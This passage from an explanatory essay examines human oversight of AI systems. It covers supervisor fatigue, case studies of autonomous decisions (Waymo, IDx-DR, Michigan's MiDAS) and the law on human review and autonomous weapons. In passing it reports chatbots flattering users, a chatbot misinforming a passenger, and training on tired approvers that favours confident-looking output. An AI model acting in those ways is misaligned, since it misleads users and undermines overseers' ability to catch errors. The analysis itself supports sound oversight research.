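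They also describe how this could reinforce itself. Developers often train and evaluate agents partly by whether people approve of what they do. A tired supervisor approves whatever looks fluent and confident. If developers treat her approvals as a sign of good work, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make the next supervisor less likely to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk they have not measured. A developer could check for it by having rested experts re-examine a sample of approved actions before using the approvals in training.

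Their remedies fall into six groups:

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | Before a risky step, the software asks the supervisor what her approval rests on |
| Fewer and better decisions | The agent finishes a unit of work and shows all its changes together |
| Monitoring the supervision | The organisation plants known errors and sees whether she catches them |
| Training and exercises | She regularly does the task without the AI |
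| Workload and scheduling | She takes enforced breaks and shares long watches with others |
| Role design | She knows the subject, and gains nothing from letting the agent's work through |

Breaks, shared watches and planted errors still work when the supervisor is too tired to realise it, which gives them an advantage over the other measures. Uber adopted several measures of this kind after the Tempe crash. Monitoring has a drawback, as Mitchell and colleagues concede. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers may use the data to rate employees. If people know the organisation times their reviews, they may simply wait longer before they click.

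These proposals draw on decades of automation research and on early studies of agents, but the paper doesn't test them. Some conflict, because friction interrupts people more and grouping actions together interrupts them less. A company would probably have to reserve friction for the few irreversible actions and group the rest.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users is some evidence that people do adapt over months. But the paid testers got worse within a single session, and a user could easily become more skilled over a year while still missing more late in each session.

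They also argue that better explanations and activity logs would help but not solve the problem, because a supervisor still needs the energy and knowledge to use them. A clear log of everything an agent did overnight is of limited use to someone who has ten minutes to read it before a meeting, unless the agent's work can wait until she has finished.

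## Deciding when the AI can act alone

When a supervisor can't step in usefully, an organisation can slow the AI down until she can, or it can let the AI decide each case alone. The second choice puts the human out of the loop, so nobody can change what happens to a particular patient or passenger. That is easiest to defend if five conditions hold:

| Condition | Kind of question | What would help to answer it |
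|---|---|---|
| The AI alone does better than the AI and a person together | Empirical, once people have agreed how bad each kind of error is | Error rates for both on the same cases |
| People can check the results soon | Empirical | How long a wrong decision takes to come to light |
| A person would be too slow or would add errors | Empirical | The time available, and trials of better ways to involve her |
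| A single failure does limited harm, or people can undo it | Partly empirical (how much harm) and partly moral (how much is acceptable) | The worst plausible case as well as the average one |
| Nobody has a claim to a human decision | Moral | Argument, and the views of the people affected |

The first and third conditions overlap, but the first can hold without the third. Suppose an AI beats a clinic's radiologists because they have ten seconds for each image. The first condition holds. The third holds only if no affordable design would make the person useful, and giving the radiologists more time might do that.

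If only some of an organisation's cases meet the conditions, it can refer the rest to people. It also has to check whether the law gives anyone a right to human review.

### A fighter jet that pulls up by itself

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force has used on its F-16 fighters since 2014, meets the conditions unusually well. It is conventional software that doesn't learn from data, but it takes control of an aircraft without the pilot's approval. Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they lose track of their height, or because they faint when a hard turn drains blood from the brain, and an alarm can't help a pilot who is unconscious.

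The software continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began an emergency climb now, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. It does nothing as long as the path clears the ground by a safe margin. When that margin is about to run out, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot.

The system waits so long because fighter pilots dive and fly low on purpose. If it stepped in early, it would spoil their manoeuvres, and they would probably switch it off. By the last moment, an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already. If she hasn't, she has probably fainted or not noticed the ground, and she no longer has time to notice, understand, decide and act. The system can't detect whether she is conscious, but after the delay, her failure to pull up is usually enough to show that she needs help.

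In 2016 a student pilot fainted in a turn over Arizona, and his aircraft dived at more than 600 knots while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it up. A needless activation causes a few seconds of unwanted climbing, and a conscious pilot can override it, so strictly she is still on the loop. Only an unconscious pilot is out of it, and he is unlikely to object that a person should have made the decision.

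### Driverless cars and the choice of benchmark

Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities. Its cars can request information from a remote worker in unusual situations, but the software does the driving, and no one is standing by to brake.

The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's crashes over about 50 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. The crashes date from 2021 to 2024, when companies had to report even trivial bumps, a rule that changed in June 2025. Because human drivers left many of their crashes unreported, the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from several companies,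 they judged that only 22% would or might have been reported.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which runs to June 2026 and covers 271.3 million driverless miles. Both leave out freeways. The figures are crashes per million miles:

| | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues: crashes worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues: injury crashes | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
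| Waymo: injury crashes | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo: crashes with serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The two sources agree closely on injury crashes overall, but they use very different benchmarks. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo adds an estimate for unreported crashes, but that would raise the lower figure only to about 1.9. It also gives more weight to areas where its cars drive most, which seems fair in principle, and busy districts have more crashes. But when benchmarks can differ fivefold, readers should check how a company chose its benchmark before they look at the percentage.

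Both benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Counting them makes sense for a city estimating what would happen if driverless taxis replaced ordinary traffic, but not for a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober, careful taxi driver. Teoh and colleagues also point out that a car is not necessarily safe just because it has a lower crash rate than the average person. There are no good figures for how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so researchers cannot calculate their crash rate directly.

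The first condition requires a comparison with a person and a machine working together, for which there is less evidence. Of Waymo's 89 crashes worth reporting, 25 happened with a human supervisor, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). But Waymo publishes only its driverless mileage, so the crash rate with a supervisor can't be calculated. The nearest substitute is an insurance study, described by Waymo and covering 25 million miles, that compared its cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which typically have better safety features. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries. This suggests that the software drives more safely than people who have some machine help, though it doesn't show how a trained supervisor would do.

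Several other limits matter:

- Driverless cars are often empty, so fewer people are there to get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked at how often crashes cause injuries once they happen. The share was 28% for driverless cars and 66% for human-driven ones. For driverless cars with someone inside it was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. They can't explain everything, because Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, and its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.
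- Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths. At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, one would expect only about six fatal crashes over its 271 million miles.
- Other companies don't publish enough mileage for a comparison, so the results apply to Waymo and not to driverless cars in general.

Even with those limits, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the city streets where the cars operate. People also learn of crashes quickly, and the Tempe crash showed that a bored supervisor may add little safety. The fourth condition is harder to meet, because a crash can kill, which nobody can undo. But a crash usually harms only a few people, and societies accept a greater risk of that from human drivers. This comparison assumes, however, that the cars fail one at a time.

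### When every car makes the same mistake

In November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into the same construction closure on Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three human drivers in a row would be less likely than one to miss the signs, unless the signs were bad. Waymo cars were involved in 11 incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). None caused a collision or an injury, but California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. The reassuring crash rates did not cover this problem because they left out freeways.

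Copies of one driving program tend to make the same mistake wherever the same conditions occur, which researchers call correlated error. They may make fewer errors on average than human drivers, who make different mistakes at different times, but their errors occur in clusters.

Suppose that *n* decisions each have a probability *p* of being wrong, and that the errors in any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always occur together. The average number of errors is *np* whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how far the number strays from that average, is

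*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

An AI with a 2% error rate makes an average of 20 errors per batch of 1,000 decisions. If the errors are unrelated, the standard deviation is about 4, so a batch with 40 errors would be very rare. If the correlation between errors is only 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 44. Many batches would then have hardly any errors, and a few would have well over a hundred. A hospital that tested the AI on one good batch could easily overestimate its safety.

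Clustering also takes away people's second chances. If five banks each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants and their mistakes are unrelated, only one good applicant in 100,000 is refused by all five. If the banks all use the same program with the same data, the figure rises to one in ten. Human loan officers share some prejudices and training, so their figure would lie somewhere in between.

The fourth condition should therefore cover a single flaw as well as a single case. The number of people a flaw harms is roughly

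people harmed per day × days until someone finds and fixes it

The second condition matters so much because it limits the number of days. Because its cars share software, Waymo could take the whole fleet off the freeways at once, which no one could do with 4,488 separate drivers. But a fix that doesn't work also leaves the fault in every car. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) says federal regulators are investigating whether a software fix worked, after reports that the cars were still illegally passing stopped school buses. The inquiry covers nearly 2,900 cars.

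### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and patients may not notice until they start to lose their sight. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, an autonomous system that checks for the condition. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether the patient needs to see a specialist. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that "autonomous" means no doctor reviews the images during the visit. A specialist still makes the final diagnosis for patients the system refers, so only the patients it clears depend entirely on the software.

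The *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics. Experts at a reading centre judged who had more than mild disease, using better images than the software received. The software identified 87.2% of those patients (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. It gave a result for 96.1% of patients, so clinics need another way to assess the remaining one in 25 or so.

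About 24% of the patients in the trial had more than mild disease. Among 1,000 patients like those in the trial, the software would find about 208 of the 238 with more than mild disease, miss 30 and refer 71 others unnecessarily. About 4% of the patients it cleared would have more than mild disease.

The trial did not compare the software with a doctor at the clinic or with a doctor using the software, so it can't settle the first condition. A later field study comes a little closer. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a Thai national programme with 7,651 patients at nine clinics, where an AI system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases and correctly cleared 95.4% of the rest. Its performance was comparable to that of retina specialists who read the images afterwards.

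The better argument for leaving the doctor out concerns the third condition, because many patients never see one. The same review describes the ACCESS trial, in which young people with diabetes got either an AI eye examination during their usual visit or a referral to an eye doctor. All of the first group completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the second. Of the patients in whom the AI found a problem, 64% went on to see an eye doctor.

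If an AI detects the disease in 87 of 100 patients who have it, and 64% of those 87 go on to see a specialist, about 56 patients will be seen. A doctor who never misses a case will find 22 if only 22 of the 100 visit. The AI would have to miss about two-thirds of cases before it did worse. This rough calculation combines an accuracy figure from adults with attendance figures from young people, so the exact numbers would differ in practice, but the gap leaves a lot of room for error.

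A trial in Rwanda measured a smaller delay. The AI had flagged images from all 275 patients for referral. Some patients were told immediately, and others only after a person had graded the images. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that 51.5% of the first group and 39.6% of the second went to the referral appointment, a difference that was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). The trial suggests that patients are more likely to attend if they get their results sooner, but it doesn't show that AI is needed to provide those results quickly. A clinic where someone could grade images while the patient waited would not meet the third condition.

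The other conditions mostly hold. Specialists soon discover unnecessary referrals, but a missed case may go unnoticed until the next screening, so the clinic could have human graders check a sample of cleared images before then. The disease usually develops slowly enough for another screening to catch it, though a patient with advanced disease could lose some sight before then. The software also can't order treatment. The maker accepts contractual liability for the results, which gives it a reason to prevent misses, but *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement exceptional.

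### Michigan's false fraud accusations

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to find people who had cheated to get benefits. It followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. For many cases it ran the whole process, from suspicion to punishment:

1. It compared what people had told the agency about their earnings with what employers had reported.
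2. If the two didn't match, it sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account that she had stopped using when her benefits ended.
3. If she didn't answer within ten days, or gave certain answers, it found that she had committed fraud.
4. It demanded the benefits back, with a penalty of up to four times that amount and interest. Someone who had received $2,000 could owe $10,000.
5. The state could then take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

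One of the rules cast suspicion on people who had reported their earnings truthfully. Employers reported earnings by the quarter, and the software sometimes spread them evenly over the weeks. If a woman earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost her job and truthfully reported no earnings for the next seven, the software would divide $6,000 by 13 and treat her as having hidden about $460 in each of those seven weeks.

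The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in 2015 and later reviewed the old ones. Of the first 22,427 reviewed, 93% were wrong. The full review covered 40,195 automatic findings up to August 2015 and found 85% wrong, or about 34,000 false accusations. People had played some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong. The state refunded about $21 million, but some people had already gone bankrupt.

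MiDAS broke all five conditions:

- The cases that involved people had about half the error rate. They may have been easier cases, so this isn't a clean comparison, but nothing suggests that the software did better alone.
- The agency could have checked the results and didn't. The false accusations came at a rate of about 50 a day for 22 months. A clerk who looked into 20 of them in the first week would have expected to find 17 wrong.
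- Nothing was urgent. Some of the claims were years old, and a phone call could have cleared up many of them.
- The penalties could ruin a household, and one bad rule affected everyone with the same pattern of work. A later refund couldn't give back a lost home.
- The agency was accusing people of deliberate dishonesty. A person accused of that has a strong claim to have someone hear her side before the punishment starts.

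The agency needed people with the time and the duty to look for evidence that the claimant was innocent. A more capable AI might have made fewer false matches, but the procedure would still have treated claimants who didn't reply as guilty. Adding a person wasn't enough either, since the error rate was still 44%.

### When people want a person to decide

Some decisions may lose part of their worth if a person doesn't make them, however accurate the AI is. Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, argues that AI should be kept out of a decision entirely when human judgement is part of what the decision must preserve. His examples include a board chair explaining a grave decision to families after a catastrophe, and a chief executive deciding to close a plant and facing its workers. At the other extreme, he would leave people out when they would make the outcome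 worse, as in defending computers against attacks that move faster than any human team can. His framework is conceptual, and he offers no test for where a given decision falls.

His examples are partly about telling people what was decided and answering to them for it, which an organisation can separate from the analysis behind the decision. An AI could estimate whether a plant will ever make a profit, and the chief executive could still decide whether to close it, explain the decision and take the workers' questions. If a program closed the plant, the workers would lose somebody who could have chosen otherwise and has to justify the decision.

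Criminal sentencing is harder to divide up. The defendant can expect the judge to listen and to give his or her own reasons. A judge who reads out a program's sentence can't really do that. Sentencing also fails the second condition, because no later event will show whether four years or five was the right sentence.

Slow or inaccurate human decisions also harm people, and the victims are easy to overlook. Diabetic patients who never got to the eye doctor did not benefit from having a human make the diagnosis. For bail, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated from their New York data that an algorithm could have jailed up to 42% fewer people without any increase in crime. If the estimate is even half right, many people sat in jail because a human made the decision, and a judge's personal attention would be little comfort to them.

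This reply is persuasive when the person affected would prefer a faster or more accurate answer, and an organisation can often ask them. For example, a clinic can offer a patient the AI's result today or an appointment with a doctor in six weeks. The reply is less persuasive for punishment, because the public also has an interest in who punishes and why. A human decision is also worth protecting only if the human really makes it, since a hurried official who approves whatever the AI recommends gives people neither accuracy nor a hearing.

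One compromise is to let the AI act alone when it decides in a person's favour, but require a human decision before anything is taken away from them. A court could let software release low-risk defendants, while only a judge could jail anyone. Michigan could have let MiDAS clear claims but not accuse claimants of fraud. Human reviewers would then have more time for the people with most to lose, who would also wait less. The rule could still harm third parties, since a wrongly released defendant may hurt somebody. Judges might also come to treat every defendant the software didn't release as dangerous, so the court would have to track how many of those defendants they still released.

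## What law and responsibility require of the human role

The law may require an organisation to involve a person even where an AI does better alone. Most such laws guarantee less than they appear to, because they require a person to be present, or available on request, but don't specify how much time that person gets or how many mistakes they have to catch.

### Loans, credit scores and the GDPR

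Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A standard example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

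Article 22 therefore doesn't always require a human in the loop. A bank that can rely on one of these exceptions may let software refuse applicants, as long as a person reviews the case of anyone who objects.

In guidelines from 2018, European data protection authorities rejected the idea that a bank could avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk sign every refusal. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines set no minimum time for a review and no test of whether reviewers ever disagree with the software.

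In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if a lender "draws strongly" on that score. In the case before the Court, a lender had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. If the Court had accepted that argument, the applicant might not have been able to get an explanation from either company, because the lender didn't know how the score was calculated.

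The law can therefore treat a credit score as the decision even when a lender employs loan officers who are supposed to weigh each score with their own judgement. The Court did not define "strongly", but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. A bank could check whether its officers decide by counting how many applicants with failing scores they approve. If they approve only two in 1,000, it would be hard to argue that they do. Approving 200 would make the argument much stronger, though it wouldn't show that the officers chose the right applicants.

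A phone company refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month, based on an automated credit check. In 2025 the Court ruled that such a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to his data, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but loosened its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A British lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions to automate a significant decision, unless the decision uses specially protected data, such as data about health or ethnicity. But it must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide a human who can intervene. The Act also treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so having someone merely sign off on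 the system's output is not enough to avoid these rules. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can define it later.

### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The EU AI Act of 2024 describes the human role in more detail. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes systems for assessing credit, hiring staff and policing, as well as AI in some products that already fall under EU safety law. Article 14 requires the company that develops such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate in the circumstances, the overseers must be able to:

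- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot signs that it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely

The article does not use the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop", which *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls "vexingly ambiguous". A radiologist could satisfy the list either by approving each result or by watching a queue with a stop button. The weakest item is probably the one on awareness of automation bias. Awareness alone is probably not enough, since the doctors in Pakistan followed planted errors despite their training.

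Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, which identifies people by comparing, for example, faces on a street camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The EU or a member state can waive this by law for police, border, migration and asylum work, where a false match can do the most harm, if it considers two checks disproportionate.

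Since either person can reject a match, the rule should stop more false matches but also lose more true ones. If each checker keeps 95% of true matches and rejects 30% of false ones, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will keep about 90% of true matches and reject 51% of false ones. That may be a good trade if a match leads to an arrest. But nearly half of the false matches would still get through, and more would if a poor image misled both checkers.

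Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need, and must follow the developer's instructions. It must also monitor the system, stop using it if it appears dangerous, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system makes or helps to make decisions about people in one of the listed areas, such as credit, the deployer must tell them it is being used.

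A chapter by the legal scholar Melanie Fink, summarised by Leiden University (2026), groups the Act's requirements by the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. The working environment is the easiest to neglect. A bank can give an officer the power to override the system and good training in the software, then set a target of 60 files an hour, which leaves one minute for each. In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) criticises the rules for requiring a competent and authorised person without explaining how a company should provide one. The Act does leave that largely to companies, and it sets no error rate that overseers must meet.

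These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that came into force six days earlier, postponed them. The new date for the listed high-risk uses is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among these uses. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Until 2 December 2027, a European bank that uses AI to assess loans has to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR but not Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act.

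### Weapons: judgement without a human in the loop

The AI Act does not cover military systems. The best-known rule for those is US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not require a human in the loop, although many people read it that way. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive covers weapons with a human in the loop, which it calls semi-autonomous, and weapons with a human on or out of the loop. It permits all three. People can exercise the required judgement beforehand, by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander who sends a weapon to search a particular valley for enemy radars for an hour may have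 met the standard, even if nobody sees the target before the weapon strikes.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. That may describe past practice, but it doesn't match the directive's text. The directive does closely regulate how the department develops and fields autonomous weapons. Senior officials must approve most of these weapons before formal development and again before the forces receive them, although the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Testers must show that a weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will break off or ask an operator if it can't.

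Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive doesn't make clear what an "appropriate" level of judgement is or who determines it. The US government has defended this flexibility, arguing that the right level differs between weapons and situations. The argument is reasonable up to a point, since a system that shoots down incoming missiles can't wait for the deliberation that a planned airstrike allows. But with a rule this flexible, an outsider can hardly ever show that someone broke it. Other militaries use equally flexible wording. British doctrine refers to "context-appropriate human involvement", and NATO to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

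The directive also covers only weapons, so it does not apply to software that recommends targets to an officer who then orders an ordinary strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. Senator Ruben Gallego replied with a letter warning that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Congress may also set limits through the annual defence bill, to which Senator Mark Kelly added a provision that would keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy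 and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, 2026). Suppliers have also tried to set limits. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that earlier in 2026 the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic after the company refused to drop contract terms against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

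A treaty with stricter rules on autonomous weapons is not close. In November 2026, the 128 states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva but could not agree to start negotiating binding rules (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block the rest. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) names Russia as the state that blocked negotiations, while *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) names both Russia and the United States. The talks will continue until 2028.

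### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that many rules of this kind do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments use algorithms in serious decisions on the condition that people oversee them.
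2. Oversight protects the public only if the overseers can tell good advice from bad and act on the difference.
3. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't.
4. Oversight therefore leaves the algorithm's flaws in place.
5. The promise of oversight nevertheless makes flawed systems look acceptable, so governments adopt tools they could not otherwise defend.
6. When a tool does harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who had the last word.

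*State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case, illustrates the fifth step. A man objected that a judge had used a secret commercial risk score when sentencing him. The state's supreme court allowed such scores as long as judges received written warnings about their limits and did not treat them as decisive. The court relied on judges to correct for a tool whose workings neither they nor the defendant could inspect.

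The third premise has held up fairly well. Most of the bail judges made results worse, and Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands. But the Pennsylvania hotline workers resisted faulty scores, and doctors who saw warnings about uncertain answers did better. People can't do the job as most policies set it up, but they might be able to under a different design. Green can accept this, because he mainly wants agencies to produce evidence that their design works.

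The fifth premise is less secure because it depends on what governments would do without oversight policies. Green infers from the policies that they legitimize bad tools, but he doesn't measure how often agencies would otherwise have decided against using those tools. Michigan's unemployment agency accused thousands of people of fraud without any human involvement, so it evidently didn't need a reviewer to feel justified. If other agencies are similar, removing the oversight requirement would leave the same tools in use with one less safeguard.

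Green proposes moving the duty from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show that its form of oversight works in practice. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. Directive 3000.09 already contains something like the first step, since senior officials must approve a weapon after seeing how it performs in tests, but it does not require public review or democratic approval. According to DefenseScoop, the department has said little about how it applies the review, although Congress now requires an annual report and notice of any waiver.

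### Who takes the blame

The danger in Green's last step is what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure over which she had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

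After the fatal crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime, and a year later they charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She deserved some of the blame for not watching the road, but so did Uber for its weak safeguards. Elish's point is about how much of the blame each should bear. The same question applies to the proposed reprimand for the Patriot officer.

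The philosopher Andreas Matthias worried about the opposite outcome, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), he starts from the common view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behaviour and control it. The maker of an ordinary machine can usually do both, but a machine that keeps learning in use may follow rules that no one wrote or can foresee. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

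A human in the loop who approves each decision closes this gap only if she can tell a wrong answer from a right one. Otherwise, she lacks the same knowledge and control that the maker lacks. Blaming her then hides the gap and makes her a crumple zone for the system's failures.

One reply to Matthias is that people control much more than single outputs. They choose to use the system, set its thresholds, decide how many staff will check it and can look at a sample of its results. There is no responsibility gap for negligence like that of Michigan's officials, who did not have to predict what the software would do because a clerk could have discovered the false accusations within a week.

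The law can also make an institution pay without finding an individual at fault. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, but the tribunal held it responsible for everything on its website. Under new EU rules that treat software as a product, people harmed by software sold after 9 December 2026 can claim for injury or damaged property without proving that the maker was careless. The rules don't cover purely financial losses, such as those caused by a wrongly refused loan.

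Compensation doesn't fully answer Matthias, who was asking about blame. A company might take every reasonable precaution and still harm someone through an error nobody could have foreseen. It could then owe the victim money even though nobody deserves punishment, as also happens in accidents without AI. The remaining gap seems tolerable if the victim gets paid and someone has a duty to fix the system.

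### One refused loan, nine purposes

Green's argument mostly treats the overseer as someone who catches errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list nine purposes a person may serve, and complain that lawmakers often require a human without deciding which of these they want.

Suppose that a baker applies for €20,000 to buy an oven, and the bank's program refuses him because his income fell last year. The fall came from two months when the city dug up his street. Each purpose calls for a different person or a different job:

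| Purpose | What the person does about this refusal | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of errors, bias and unusual cases | A loan officer learns about the roadworks and approves the loan | The full file, time, and power to change the result |
| Resilience | An engineer halts the program when a bad data feed makes it refuse nearly everyone | A view of all decisions, a stop button and a manual fallback |
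| Justification | An officer gives the baker reasons for the refusal | Knowledge of the real reasons |
| Dignity | Someone listens to the baker and treats him as more than a score | Time and attention |
| Accountability | A director answers to the regulator if the refusal was unlawful | Authority over the system, but no need to see the file |
| Standing in | An official's presence shows that the bank has applied human values | Little, which makes this easy to fake |
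| Friction | A required signature slows the bank down before it refuses thousands of people | The power to delay |
| Keeping a job ("warm body") | A loan officer stays employed | A post |
| Interface | An adviser helps the baker understand the form and apply again | Knowledge of the software and of customers |

If a bank gives all of these jobs to one officer with two minutes per file, the officer will probably do only the last few. Some of the jobs conflict. Friction helps when a program is repeating the same mistake thousands of times, but it also makes the baker wait. An officer who listens to applicants like him may be moved by a good story and approve loans that people can't repay, so a bank that wants to treat applicants with dignity may lose some accuracy.

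The list answers Green, because a person who adds no accuracy may still be worth having. The baker can reasonably want someone to hear him even if the answer stays the same. But this defence works only if the person really listens or is really accountable for the decision, so Green's objection still applies to a clerk who just reads out the score.

Appeals avoid part of the problem with relying on people to catch errors. A reviewer who checks every refusal mostly has the same information as the program, and after a few hundred files she may stop looking closely. In an appeal, the baker brings a fact that the program didn't have, and he has a strong reason to bring it. The reviewer also sees far fewer cases. But appeals help only those who make them. Many of the people whom Michigan accused had never seen the questionnaire, and a busy baker may go without the oven rather than appeal. A bank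 could compensate by also reviewing a random sample of uncontested refusals.

The accountable person should normally be someone other than the loan officer. The officer didn't choose the program or set its threshold, and she can't change her workload. If the bank names her as responsible, it creates a crumple zone. A director who can switch the program off has the control that Matthias's condition requires.

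### The people around the overseer

All of these roles treat the overseer as an individual. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people than the law recognises. She draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law comes from dealing with other people at work and is not just knowledge in a professional's head. If so, the ability to oversee an AI also comes from working with others, and an organisation can't create it just by training one person and giving her a stop button.

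Banks discusses how the professionals who use an AI relate to each other, to its developers, and to the people their decisions affect. She expects AI to weaken professionals' relationships with each other. A loan officer who is unsure about the baker might once have asked a colleague, but a precise-looking score can make asking seem unnecessary. Chatbots may also make people less willing to hear criticism. Banks cites a study in which leading models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that agreed with them.

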